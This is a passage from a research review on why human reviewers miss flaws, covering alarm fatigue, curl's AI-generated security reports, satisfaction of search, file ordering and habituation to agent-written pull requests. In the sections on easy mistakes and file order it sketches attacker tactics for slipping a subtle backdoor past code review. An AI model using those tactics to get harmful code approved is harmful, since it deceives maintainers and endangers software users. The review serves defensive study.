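Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (for example, 14% instead of 20%). Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year was five percentage points higher. Clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed 88% of its repeats.

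The number of patients and visits had no detectable effect. This doesn't fit well with the view that busy people pay less attention to warnings. However, the researchers counted visits per year and had no data on time pressure, so they could have missed short busy periods, which even doctors with few patients can have.

The study also found little sign that people got used to alerts. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and acceptance may have declined because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. However, six reminders is a small number, and Ancker and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

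These results don't establish that clinicians ignored alerts they should have followed, because nobody checked which dismissals were mistakes. In one result, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, not fewer. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this.

They cite another study in which pharmacists dismissed 93% of alerts before a hospital removed irrelevant ones, and 86% afterwards. Removing those alerts could have caused this drop even if the pharmacists had not recovered from alarm fatigue. If they accepted 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital then removed 500 that they had always dismissed, they would accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the share dismissed would fall from 93% to 86% without any change in their behavior.

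The most relevant result comes from a review of patient records, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which experts judged whether dismissals of drug warnings were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate dismissals was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is some evidence that bad warnings make people less responsive to good ones, and it suggests that separating unimportant warnings from important ones would help.

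Asking people whether they feel fatigued may not reveal the problem. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some staff said that useless alerts caused them little fatigue because they didn't rely on the alerts. These staff would also get no benefit from correct alerts.

### Analysts who check security alerts

Large organisations employ analysts in security operations centres to watch for attacks and check alerts from detection software. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), false alarms often make up more than 95% of the alerts from intrusion detection systems. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study of analysts' views, argues that alarms that are easier to interpret would reduce burnout and improve decisions.

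It is less clear how much false alerts harm detection. *Cry Wolf* describes a platform for experiments on analysts, built partly because so few existed. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed people who work in security operations centres and found that managers and analysts disagreed about what was going wrong. According to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), they also argued that false positives did not significantly affect how the centres operated.

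In that 2026 study, 12 employees of a security operations centre assessed real alarms from their own workplace. They correctly judged whether an alarm was a real problem in 83% of cases, but hardly ever gave a correct justification. The 83% covers both real problems and false alarms, so it doesn't show how many attacks they would have let through. Their justifications may have been poor because analysts recognise familiar false alarms without working through the evidence. This would be quick and usually right, but an attacker could exploit it by imitating a familiar false alarm.

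Analysts can also silence false alarms permanently by adding exceptions to the detection rules. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that such exceptions accumulate and persist. Analysts then have fewer alerts to review, but an attack that matches an old exception won't raise an alert.

### How curl's security reports changed

Security reports are the closest equivalent to these alarms in open source. Each one describes an alleged flaw that an attacker could exploit, and someone on the project has to check whether it is real. The data-transfer tool curl is a good case to study because its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports it gets.

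The curl project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. By Stenberg's count, it received 520 reports in its first six years, of which 78 (15%) were confirmed vulnerabilities and 104 (20%) were ordinary bugs. Nearly two thirds identified no problem, and he had marked only 11 reports as AI slop, so curl's security team was dealing with mostly false alarms well before AI made them worse.

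In December 2024, Stenberg counted about two reports a week and put the obvious slop at roughly 7%. The junk became much more frequent during 2025. Stenberg told curl's mailing list that in one week that December, the project received six reports, two of them clearly slop and one real. Three or four of the security team's seven members usually worked on each report, spending half an hour to three hours apiece. At that rate, six reports would take 9 to 72 hours of their combined time.

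Alarm fatigue would have been most dangerous in that situation. All three vulnerabilities awaiting publication that December had been found with AI-powered tools, so a team that had learned to dismiss anything that read like AI output would have risked missing them.

The curl project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026 and moved its reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. The move worked badly, and in *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. On 12 February, Stenberg wrote that the number of reports had fallen, although some slop had already reached the new inbox. A month later, he thought it was too early to draw conclusions.

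By April, reports arrived at about double the 2025 rate, but they were much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024. His December 2024 email put the share of valid reports nearer 7%, so the baseline is uncertain, but on either figure the share appears to have recovered from the worst of the slop.

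Ending the bounty probably doesn't explain the improvement. When someone asked what curl had done, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll on social media, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. It is unlikely that all of these projects changed their rewards at the same time. Ending the bounty may still have discouraged some junk, and nobody knows how many reports curl would get if it still paid for them.

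### When most of the reports are real

Valid reports found with AI now also arrive in large numbers. In late May 2026, Stenberg reported that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, and by mid-June there were eighteen. In November, Stenberg said 81 had been confirmed so far in 2026, more than the bounty had produced in its first six years.

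A flood of real reports causes overload rather than alarm fatigue. Maintainers can close a false report once they disprove it, but after confirming a real one they also have to write a fix, work out which versions have the flaw and publish an advisory. Better detectors can relieve alarm fatigue, but they would add to this workload. Maintainers also can't sensibly discount the reports. Some people tell Stenberg to ignore anything that involved AI, and he answers that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave curl's users exposed.

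In September, curl's team received a report of a flaw they rated high severity, the first in almost three years. They confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward to fix it, along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026). Alarm fatigue might have slowed their response. One case can't rule it out, but the team could evidently still recognise an important report among hundreds of minor ones.

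The maintainers were still under severe strain. Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than ever before and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. He says that the maintainers felt relief within days and that no emergency came up, but that they don't yet know whether attackers gained anything.

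Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, so that more people can help. Attackers can read those reports too, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

The new reports exaggerate, which is a different weakness from that of the old slop. On 5 November an automated scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four. In total, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. They resemble the intensive-care alarms that correctly described a patient who didn't need help.

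Partly in response, curl has become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability. In signal detection terms, the team has raised its criterion. Stenberg's reason is that many of the new reports depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The change could resemble the start of alarm fatigue, since people who have seen many trivial reports are now dismissing more of them. But the team makes these decisions in public and will reconsider if someone offers a convincing argument. This gives others a chance to catch a mistake, which they would not have if a tired reviewer quietly stopped caring.

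### Code checkers and review bots

Static analysers, which look for likely mistakes in code without running it, and AI review bots can both attach warnings to pull requests. Even a low error rate adds up because any line can trigger a false warning. If a checker wrongly flags one line in 100, thirty pull requests a week of 93 lines each (the median for agent-supported changes in the Java study) would produce about 28 false warnings. At one line in 1,000, there would be about three.

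curl's experience with AI tools has been mostly good. In a post about a scan by Anthropic's Mythos model, Stenberg says that review bots regularly point out problems in pull requests, which the team then fixes, and that these supplement human review. Other AI scanners had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. The Mythos scan in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team agreed with one, treated another as an ordinary bug and rejected three. Yet the same scan listed about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false positives, so a maintainer would be right to trust its bug reports more than its claims about security.

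If programmers behave like the clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study, maintainers would learn to scroll past comments from a bot that posts the same warning whenever a contributor revises a pull request. Showing each warning once would be an easy change, though the clinic data can't establish that it would help reviewers catch more flaws.

### Reports ask for action, pull requests for approval

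The hospital and security studies apply fairly directly to security reports, because a maintainer who ignores a true report leaves a flaw in the program, just as a nurse who ignores a true alarm leaves a patient untreated. The studies apply less well to ordinary pull requests, which are requests for approval and normally change nothing if the maintainer ignores them.

Alarm fatigue is more likely to let harmful code through when approving is the quickest way to stop the alerts. An employee who gets constant reminders about an unreviewed change can end them by clicking "approve", much as the Uber contractor could end the login prompts by accepting one. Volunteers can more easily leave a change unreviewed or close it.

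Alarm fatigue can also make reviewers discount valid warnings about a pull request. In the AISI incident, the maintainer refused the malicious code after a member of the public warned that it was dangerous. A maintainer who had received dozens of baseless warnings that month might have taken this one less seriously. A reviewer might likewise discount a scanner's correct warning if it appeared among 28 false ones.

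A flood of reports can weaken code review even if maintainers take every report seriously, because it uses up their time. Stenberg writes that during the July pause curl's maintainers could finally review some of the waiting pull requests. In the earlier model, losing half the week's reading time to security reports would more than double the reviewer's chance of missing a harmful change.

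## Why finding one flaw can hide the next

Alarm fatigue sets in when most warnings are worthless, but finding something real can also make people miss things. The tendency to miss a second target after finding a first in the same item is called satisfaction of search, and radiologists have written about it since the 1960s. Someone reading a chest X-ray might spot a broken rib, report it and overlook a faint shadow on the lung that they would probably have seen if the rib had been intact.

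Many psychologists now prefer the term "subsequent search misses" because they aren't sure that satisfaction is the cause. In *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that these misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological error. Untrained people searching for letters on a screen make the same mistake. Unlike misses of rare targets, these misses depend on what else the person has found in the same picture.

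### Three possible causes

The oldest explanation is that people stop searching too early. A radiologist who has found a fracture that explains the patient's pain may feel the job is done. Similarly, a code reviewer who finds a crash might ask for a fix and go straight to the next pull request.

After finding one flaw, people may also start looking for more of the same kind. In a simulated baggage check with close to 100 possible targets, participants missed fewer second targets when the two were identical, such as two pistols, than when they were different. A reviewer who notices a badly named variable might start hunting for other bad names. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants still missed some identical second targets.

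Or the first find may use up attention or memory needed for the rest of the search. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the screen after they found it, perhaps because they no longer had to keep track of it. Another cause is a brief lapse about 200 to 500 milliseconds after people look at a first target. That lapse probably matters little in code review, because a reviewer can reread a line. But keeping a complicated bug in mind while reading the next file could be a burden.

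Adamo and colleagues found only mixed support for early stopping. In a 1991 study, radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on X-rays with one, though they still missed second abnormalities. A 1995 study found shorter reading times, but the radiologists had at most 30 seconds per X-ray and ran out of time on more than 80% of them. Eye-tracking showed that people usually kept looking after their first find. But people who spent less time looking after a first find missed more second targets, and people who expected another target looked for longer. Adamo and colleagues conclude that all three explanations have some support but none covers all the evidence.

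### Faces hidden in forest pictures

The results may be mixed partly because most of the radiology studies measured total viewing time. This includes the time spent examining and reporting the first find, so someone who stops searching early can still take as long overall. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) designed a task that let them subtract the reporting time.

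Sixty people without medical training searched 60 pictures of forests and jungles for see-through human faces. Each picture contained zero, one or two faces, and each face was either fairly obvious or faint. Participants clicked every face they found, answered a few questions about it, and clicked an X when they thought there were no more. They had 30 minutes, an average of 30 seconds per picture.

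For 36 of the pictures, the researchers made one version with only the obvious face, one with only the faint face, and one with both. The faint face was identical and in the same spot in both versions that included it. Each participant saw one version of each picture. Eighteen radiologists at a conference in Vienna did a shorter version of the task.

| | Faint face alone | Faint face with an obvious one |
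|---|---|---|
| Lay participants who found the faint face | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| Radiologists who found the faint face | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Time before lay participants gave up, if they missed it | 16.5 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
| Time before radiologists gave up, if they missed it | 31.9 seconds | 21.2 seconds |

Both groups found fewer faint faces, and stopped searching sooner, when there was an obvious face to find first. A programming error kept the researchers from subtracting the radiologists' reporting time, so the real difference in the radiologists' search time was probably larger than the table shows. Lay participants who kept looking longer after finding an obvious face tended to show less satisfaction of search, although the correlation was modest (*r* = −0.32).

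Hollingworth and colleagues also corrected for a common bias in measuring the effect. People sometimes find the faint face first, usually when it happens to be easy to see. Counting only the pictures where they found the obvious face first leaves out these easy cases, which makes people look worse at finding second targets than they are. After the correction, lay participants should have found the faint face 55.4% of the time if the obvious one had no effect, but they found it 46.2% of the time.

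This is good evidence that early stopping can be a substantial cause, at least in a task like this one. The faint faces were hard to see, only 12 of the 60 pictures contained two faces, and participants knew that time was limited, all of which might encourage people to move on. The time limit can't be the only reason, because the lay participants used an average of about 19 of their 30 seconds. The radiologists' results are less certain, because only 18 took part and the researchers had estimated they needed about 40. The experiments also don't rule out the other two causes.

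### An easy mistake in front of a dangerous one

AI-written code could create similar conditions for a reviewer. Suppose a coding agent submits a change that crashes on empty input and also, less visibly, lets users read each other's files. The reviewer finds the crash within a minute and asks for a fix. If thirty pull requests are waiting, the reviewer will be strongly tempted to stop there.

Stopping early is less dangerous in code review than in radiology, because asking for a fix also keeps the hidden flaw out of the program for now. The risk comes in the next round, when the agent can correct the crash within minutes and the reviewer may check only the correction and approve the rest. The change most likely to cause trouble looks good except for one or two easily fixed mistakes, since a maintainer is likely to close a change with many obvious mistakes outright.

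An attacker could plant those mistakes on purpose. The maintainer would think the review had worked, and a quick, polite correction would make the contributor look cooperative. None of the attacks described earlier is known to have used this trick.

The second explanation, looking for more of the same, could matter even if the reviewer reads to the end. In *Less is More* (2022), developers who were told to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability than those who were given no instructions to do so. One participant who missed a vulnerability said they had been concentrating on structure and readability. A reviewer who has just found three clumsy functions may well be concentrating on the same things. But the researchers didn't vary the number of clumsy functions, so the experiment shows only that a reviewer's goal affects what they find.

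The first flaw can also come from an AI reviewer. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, gave 29 developers programs with planted problems, sometimes together with a review by ChatGPT. Developers who started from that review kept 89% of the issues it raised, on average. They mostly commented on the places it mentioned, while developers who started without a review commented on a much wider range of places. This narrower focus did not significantly change how many serious problems developers found, but with 72 reviews split among three conditions, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate drop.

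### When someone else has found the first bug

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether an existing review comment affects what the next reviewer finds. They gave each of 85 developers one of two code changes. Each change contained two bugs of the same type and one of a different type. About half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs.

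One comment was about a missing check for null, a value that means "nothing here" and can crash a Java program. Reviewers often assume that other code has already done this check. The other was about an unhandled corner case, an unusual input of the kind reviewers normally look for.

| | With the comment | Without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Comment about null: found the matching bug | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
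| Comment about null: found the different bug | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Comment about a corner case: found the matching bug | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Comment about a corner case: found the different bug | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about null made reviewers much more likely to find the matching bug, presumably by reminding them to check for something they would otherwise have skipped. Neither comment significantly reduced their chance of finding the other kind of bug. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments are useful reminders and don't distract reviewers from other problems.

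There is strong evidence that comments can help, but much weaker evidence that they do no harm. For the null comment, the odds of finding the different bug were 0.43 times as high with the comment as without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 2.00, which is compatible with anything from a severe loss to a doubling. Across both changes, 63% of developers who saw a comment found the different bug, compared with 71% of those who didn't. This gap of about nine percentage points is close to the ten-point gap among lay participants in the forest experiment, but chance could easily have produced it in a sample this small.

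The experiment also differs from satisfaction of search because someone else had found the first bug. Reading a comment takes less effort than discovering a bug and may not give the reviewer the same feeling of having done the job. Developers were also instructed to find as many bugs as possible, which would have discouraged them from stopping after one.

### Files at the end of the list

GitHub and other common review tools list changed files in alphabetical order, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues studied 219,476 pull requests in 138 popular Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and whether a file contained tests. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) reports the same pattern and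 finds that listing files by the size of the change puts the files that need the most review effort nearer the top.

Fregnan and colleagues then asked 106 people to review a change to five files with two unrelated defects, one in the first file and one in the last. In one defect, the code contradicted its own documentation in a corner case. The other was a missing "break", a Java instruction that stops the program from continuing into the next case. About half the participants saw the corner-case file first and the missing-break file last, and the rest saw them in the opposite order.

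| | File shown first | File shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Found the corner-case defect | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Found the missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Reviewers had 64% lower odds of finding the corner case when it was in the last file, a significant difference. Position made no significant difference for the missing break (*p* = 0.35). Fregnan and colleagues suggest that people can recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern without much thought, whereas the corner case required them to compare the code with its documentation. That is plausible, and it would be bad for security, since subtle vulnerabilities usually take more thought to find. But the estimated effect was in the same direction for both defects, and the experiment was too small to show that position matters more for one than for the other.

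Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. But nearly three quarters of them said the file's position had not affected whether they found the corner case. Developers seem more concerned when asked about file order in general. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers in *Breaking the Alphabet*, and 63.9% expressed concern that the default order might make them miss bugs.

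An attacker who adds a new file can often choose its name, and so roughly where it appears in the list of changed files. That could help hide a flaw in a long pull request, though many reviewers don't follow the default order. In an analysis of more than 23,000 pull requests that Rahman and colleagues cite, 44.6% had comments out of that order.

### Evidence from 330,343 pull requests

The same three researchers then looked for signs of the problem in the history of real projects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, including only pull requests that changed at least two files. They estimated that 56.7% of files in first position still contained a bug after review, which they call a latent bug, compared with 61.5% of files in 30th position.

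That increase is small, and file order may not have caused it. Only large pull requests have a 30th file, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with the effect of size. Alphabetical order also tends to group similar files, and some kinds of file have more bugs than others. Across all files, the correlation between position and latent bugs was only 0.022.

A bigger difficulty is how the researchers identified latent bugs. They looked at the next pull request that changed the same file, and if the description of any change to that file contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", they counted the earlier review as having missed a bug. By this measure, more than half of the files had one. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 384 descriptions and agreed with nearly all of the labels, so the words do seem to identify bug fixes. But the fix might concern a bug that predated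 the earlier pull request, or a requirement that nobody had at the time. Files that need constant repair will also score badly however well people review them, and a backdoor that nobody discovers will not be counted.

The latent bug rate was above 60% for pull requests that changed two or three files and above 59% for those that changed 20 or more, but only 35.1% for those that changed ten. Rahman and colleagues think very small changes can give reviewers too little context to judge whether the code is right, while large ones give them more than they can keep track of. A change of around ten files might be a good compromise.

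The way bugs were measured may also explain the result. Small pull requests are often repairs, and a file that has just needed one repair may soon need another. This could raise the rate for small changes even if reviewers handled them perfectly. The researchers did not adjust for how complex each file was or how often it changed, and they advise projects not to treat ten files as a target.

The clearest finding is that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file with a 30% chance of a comment in a pull request of two files would have about an 8% chance in one of 20. Pull requests started by agents are more likely than others to touch several files, so this probably affects AI-written code more. A reviewer may read a file carefully without commenting on it, but it is hard to believe that reviewers read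 20 files as closely as two.

Files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment in the earlier review. Satisfaction of search could explain this pattern if reviewers commented on one problem and missed another in the same file. A simpler explanation may be that difficult files get more comments and have more bugs.

### Telling the two effects apart

Reviewers can pay less attention to later files because of a position effect, which occurs whether or not they have found anything, or because of satisfaction of search, in which finding one flaw makes them look less carefully for others. Showing the riskiest files first would help with a position effect, while a reviewer who habitually stops after the first find might need a reminder to finish reading.

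The file-position experiment can't separate the two, because every participant's change contained both defects. When the corner case was in the last file, the missing break was always in the first. Fregnan and colleagues checked whether finding one defect affected the chance of finding the other and saw no sign that it did. Among participants who had the missing break first, 11 of the 26 who found it also found the corner case (42%), compared with 7 of the 24 who missed it (29%). Spadini and colleagues made a similar check and also found no significant effect.

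Such checks can easily miss satisfaction of search, because good reviewers tend to find both flaws. Suppose half of a group are careful reviewers who find any given flaw 80% of the time, and the other half are careless and find it 20% of the time. If finding one flaw had no effect on finding the next, 68% of the people who found the first would also find the second, compared with 32% of those who missed the first. If finding the first flaw instead made everyone a quarter less likely to find the second, the 68% would fall to 51%. That is still well above 32%, so the people who found the first flaw would do better on the second despite satisfaction of search.

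A direct test would therefore have to copy the forest experiment and vary whether there is an obvious flaw. Researchers would write a set of short code changes, each in three versions, with an obvious flaw, a subtle flaw or both. Each reviewer would see only one version of a change. The subtle flaw would stay on the same line of the same file, so its position couldn't explain any difference in how often reviewers found it.

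An experiment would need about 390 reviews with the obvious flaw and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 58% to 48% at the usual significance level. The experiments by Fregnan, Spadini and their colleagues had at most 56 people in a group, each doing one review. About 100 reviewers would be enough if each read twelve ten-minute changes, four in each version, which would take 200 hours in total.

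Researchers could measure how long reviewers kept reading after they found the obvious flaw by timing each comment and subtracting the time spent writing about that flaw. They could also make the obvious flaw a security problem in some changes and a crash in others, to see whether reviewers then look for more flaws of the same kind. To include AI authorship, they could use the method from *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), in which researchers planted faults in code and told only some participants that an invented AI tool had written it.

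Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 people review a change that contained a vulnerability and an ordinary bug. They then warned the participants that there was a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was, and asked those who had missed it to look again. A significant portion of them found it, but 60 people still could not. Everyone's change contained both flaws, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ordinary bug distracted anyone. A direct test of that distraction could include the same second look to help explain why reviewers missed a flaw. Those who found the subtler flaw only after a warning would probably have stopped early or been looking for something else, while those who still missed it probably couldn't recognise it.

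Finally, the researchers would send the change back with only the obvious flaw corrected and ask each reviewer whether to merge it. None of these experiments included that second round, which is when a project would merge the subtle flaw.

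## How reviewers change as they see more AI-written code

The experiments on file order and review comments gave each person one change to review. A maintainer who works with coding agents may read hundreds of similar changes over several months, and their standards could slip. An attacker might then get one harmful change approved by making it look like the agent's earlier work, without having to flood the maintainer with changes.

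### Three explanations for more approvals

Habituation is a decline in response or scrutiny after repeated exposure to similar items. A maintainer who has read fifty tidy changes from an agent might skim the next one because it looks like the others. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less carefully because it has usually worked. Complacency depends on a good record, so an agent that keeps making obvious mistakes shouldn't cause it. Justified trust means relying on a system about as much as its performance deserves. If an agent's error rate falls from 20% of its changes to 5%, a good reviewer should approve more of them.

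| Explanation | Approvals | Effort per change | Missed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Rise with repetition, even if the code is no better | Falls | Reviewers miss a larger share |
| Automation complacency | Rise for agents with a good record | Falls for those agents | Reviewers miss a larger share from those agents |
| Justified trust | Rise as far as the code improves | May fall where little can go wrong | No more defects get through than before |

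More approvals and less effort fit all three explanations, because a sensible reviewer also spends less time on work that seldom needs correcting. Researchers would have to look at missed defects to tell the explanations apart.

People who use AI describe a mixture of these. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its output without checking it properly. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless", which is close to a definition of complacency. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Others said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake.

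Trust can be justified for ordinary mistakes and still be misplaced for attacks, since an agent's good record is little protection against prompt injection.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

The most direct evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The study used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It covered 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, over about seven months ending in July 2025. The median person did 17 reviews, and 52 people did 50 or more.

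A GitHub reviewer can approve a change, request changes or just leave comments. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and split them at the midpoint. Reviewers approved in 30.1% of their early reviews and 36.8% of their late ones. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. The gap is wider between the first and last tenths of people's reviews:

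| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median delay between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 hours in the late half. The delay includes the time a pull request spent waiting, so it could rise even if reviewers were getting careless. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading, and they conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits the results best, although they measured neither workload nor reading time.

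Yu and colleagues base their argument for habituation mainly on the 22% drop in comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most (Spearman's *ρ* = −0.56). If the reviewers' trust were justified, Yu and colleagues would expect them to keep inspecting code as closely as before.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. Suppose, using invented figures, that approving reviews contain 0.3 comments on average and all other reviews 1.3, and that neither average changes over time. The rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would by itself lower the overall average from 1.02 to 0.88, about two thirds of the drop that Yu and colleagues found. Whatever the real averages are, the rise in approvals must account for some of the drop if approving reviews contain fewer comments than others.

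Three months later, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined the wording of 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. They expected comments to become vaguer or more repetitive with experience, but found no reliable decline in the range of vocabulary, the amount of technical detail or the share of comments that asked for something specific. The average comment had 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. This result doesn't suggest that the reviewers had stopped paying attention, although inattentive reviewers could still write an occasional good comment. The follow-up also describes the rise in approvals as small (0.25 standard deviations) and gradual.

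### Could the agents have improved?

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations, including whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general. They collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' changes and 37.8% for people's. By June, the rate for people's changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes. General leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation, although this comparison is between groups of reviewers, and only 26 reviewers had enough data to be compared individually. However, approvals would also rise only for agents if their code was improving.

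The median size of agents' pull requests stayed about the same, so shorter changes don't explain the rise in approvals. But two 50-line changes can differ greatly in quality and difficulty.

Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of time, since better agents should raise approvals among new and experienced reviewers alike. They ran a separate regression for each of 343 reviewers. More experience was associated with more approvals for 65% of reviewers, while later dates were associated with more approvals for only 46%. But a person's review count always rises with the date, and a median of 17 reviews per person is little data for separating the two effects.

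The increase also varied by agent. It was 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3) and 3.8 for Devin (−0.8 to 8.3), with no clear change for Codex or Cursor. Among people who reviewed code from more than one agent, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, but the groups were small and all of these agents received updates during 2025.

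The study doesn't measure the quality of the code, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. According to the follow-up, the cleanest test would be defects found after merging, but AIDev doesn't record them.

The approval rate could also rise without agents getting better or reviewers getting worse. The rate counts reviews, and one pull request can have several. If a reviewer comments twice and then approves, one review in three is an approval. If the next pull request needs only one round of comments, one review in two is an approval, although the reviewer approved both pull requests in the end. People may also get better at using agents. Many reviewers of agents' code also assigned the agents' tasks, and with practice they may write clearer instructions and stop assigning work that agents do badly.

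### What counts as a review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines who reviews agents' pull requests, using the same dataset. A person visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9% of the 33,596 pull requests. AI agents alone reviewed another 22.7%, and the rest had no recorded review.

These low figures partly reflect the kinds of projects that use agents. Duma and colleagues also compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same repositories. People took part in nearly the same share of both, 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones.

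Among people's comments on agents' pull requests, 25.9% were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human pull requests. Someone can give such an instruction without having read the code, and it still counts as human participation in a review. Duma and colleagues also put "LGTM" ("looks good to me") in the same category as detailed criticism, because the people labelling comments often disagreed about how to separate the two.

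Review records can be misleading in other ways. Some automated reviewers use ordinary user accounts, and Duma and colleagues had to remove 588 comments on agents' pull requests that the dataset had wrongly attributed to people. Reviewers can also approve a pull request on GitHub in a couple of clicks without opening every file. But Duma and colleagues count a silent approval as no review, which may miss people who read the code and left no comment.

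Superficial review also happens with human-written code. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies of "rubber-stamping" in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments and 18% had an "LGTM" review. An agent's pull request that gets no comments or only a short approval is therefore weak evidence that AI has changed how people review.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, a larger project-level comparison, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report a trend that they say is the opposite of the habituation Yu and colleagues reported in *Habituation at the Gate*. They collected the full pull request histories of a sample of public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests by people.

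Both results could be true. A project might start requiring a person to review every agent's change while its reviewers become quicker to approve. The two studies also cover different periods, and most of the improvement came after the AIDev data ends.

Agarwal and colleagues found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had launched the agent. By comparison, 21.5% of human pull requests were examined only by their own author. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than people's if the developer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. Such a developer knows what the change is for, which helps in reviewing it, but also wants the task finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it.

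*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also reports a result that depends on the method. It covers 2,135 open source repositories belonging to AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the median gap for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active accounts probably caused it. People reviewed less than 30% of pull requests from accounts that used automation to submit them in bulk.

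In the same repositories, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other pull requests. Reviewers may be paying less attention to everything, or the changes may contain more lines that need no comment.

### What reviewers say about plausible code

If habituation were strong, reviewers experienced with AI-written code should trust it more than newcomers do. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each answered matching questions about changes written by people and by AI.

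| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
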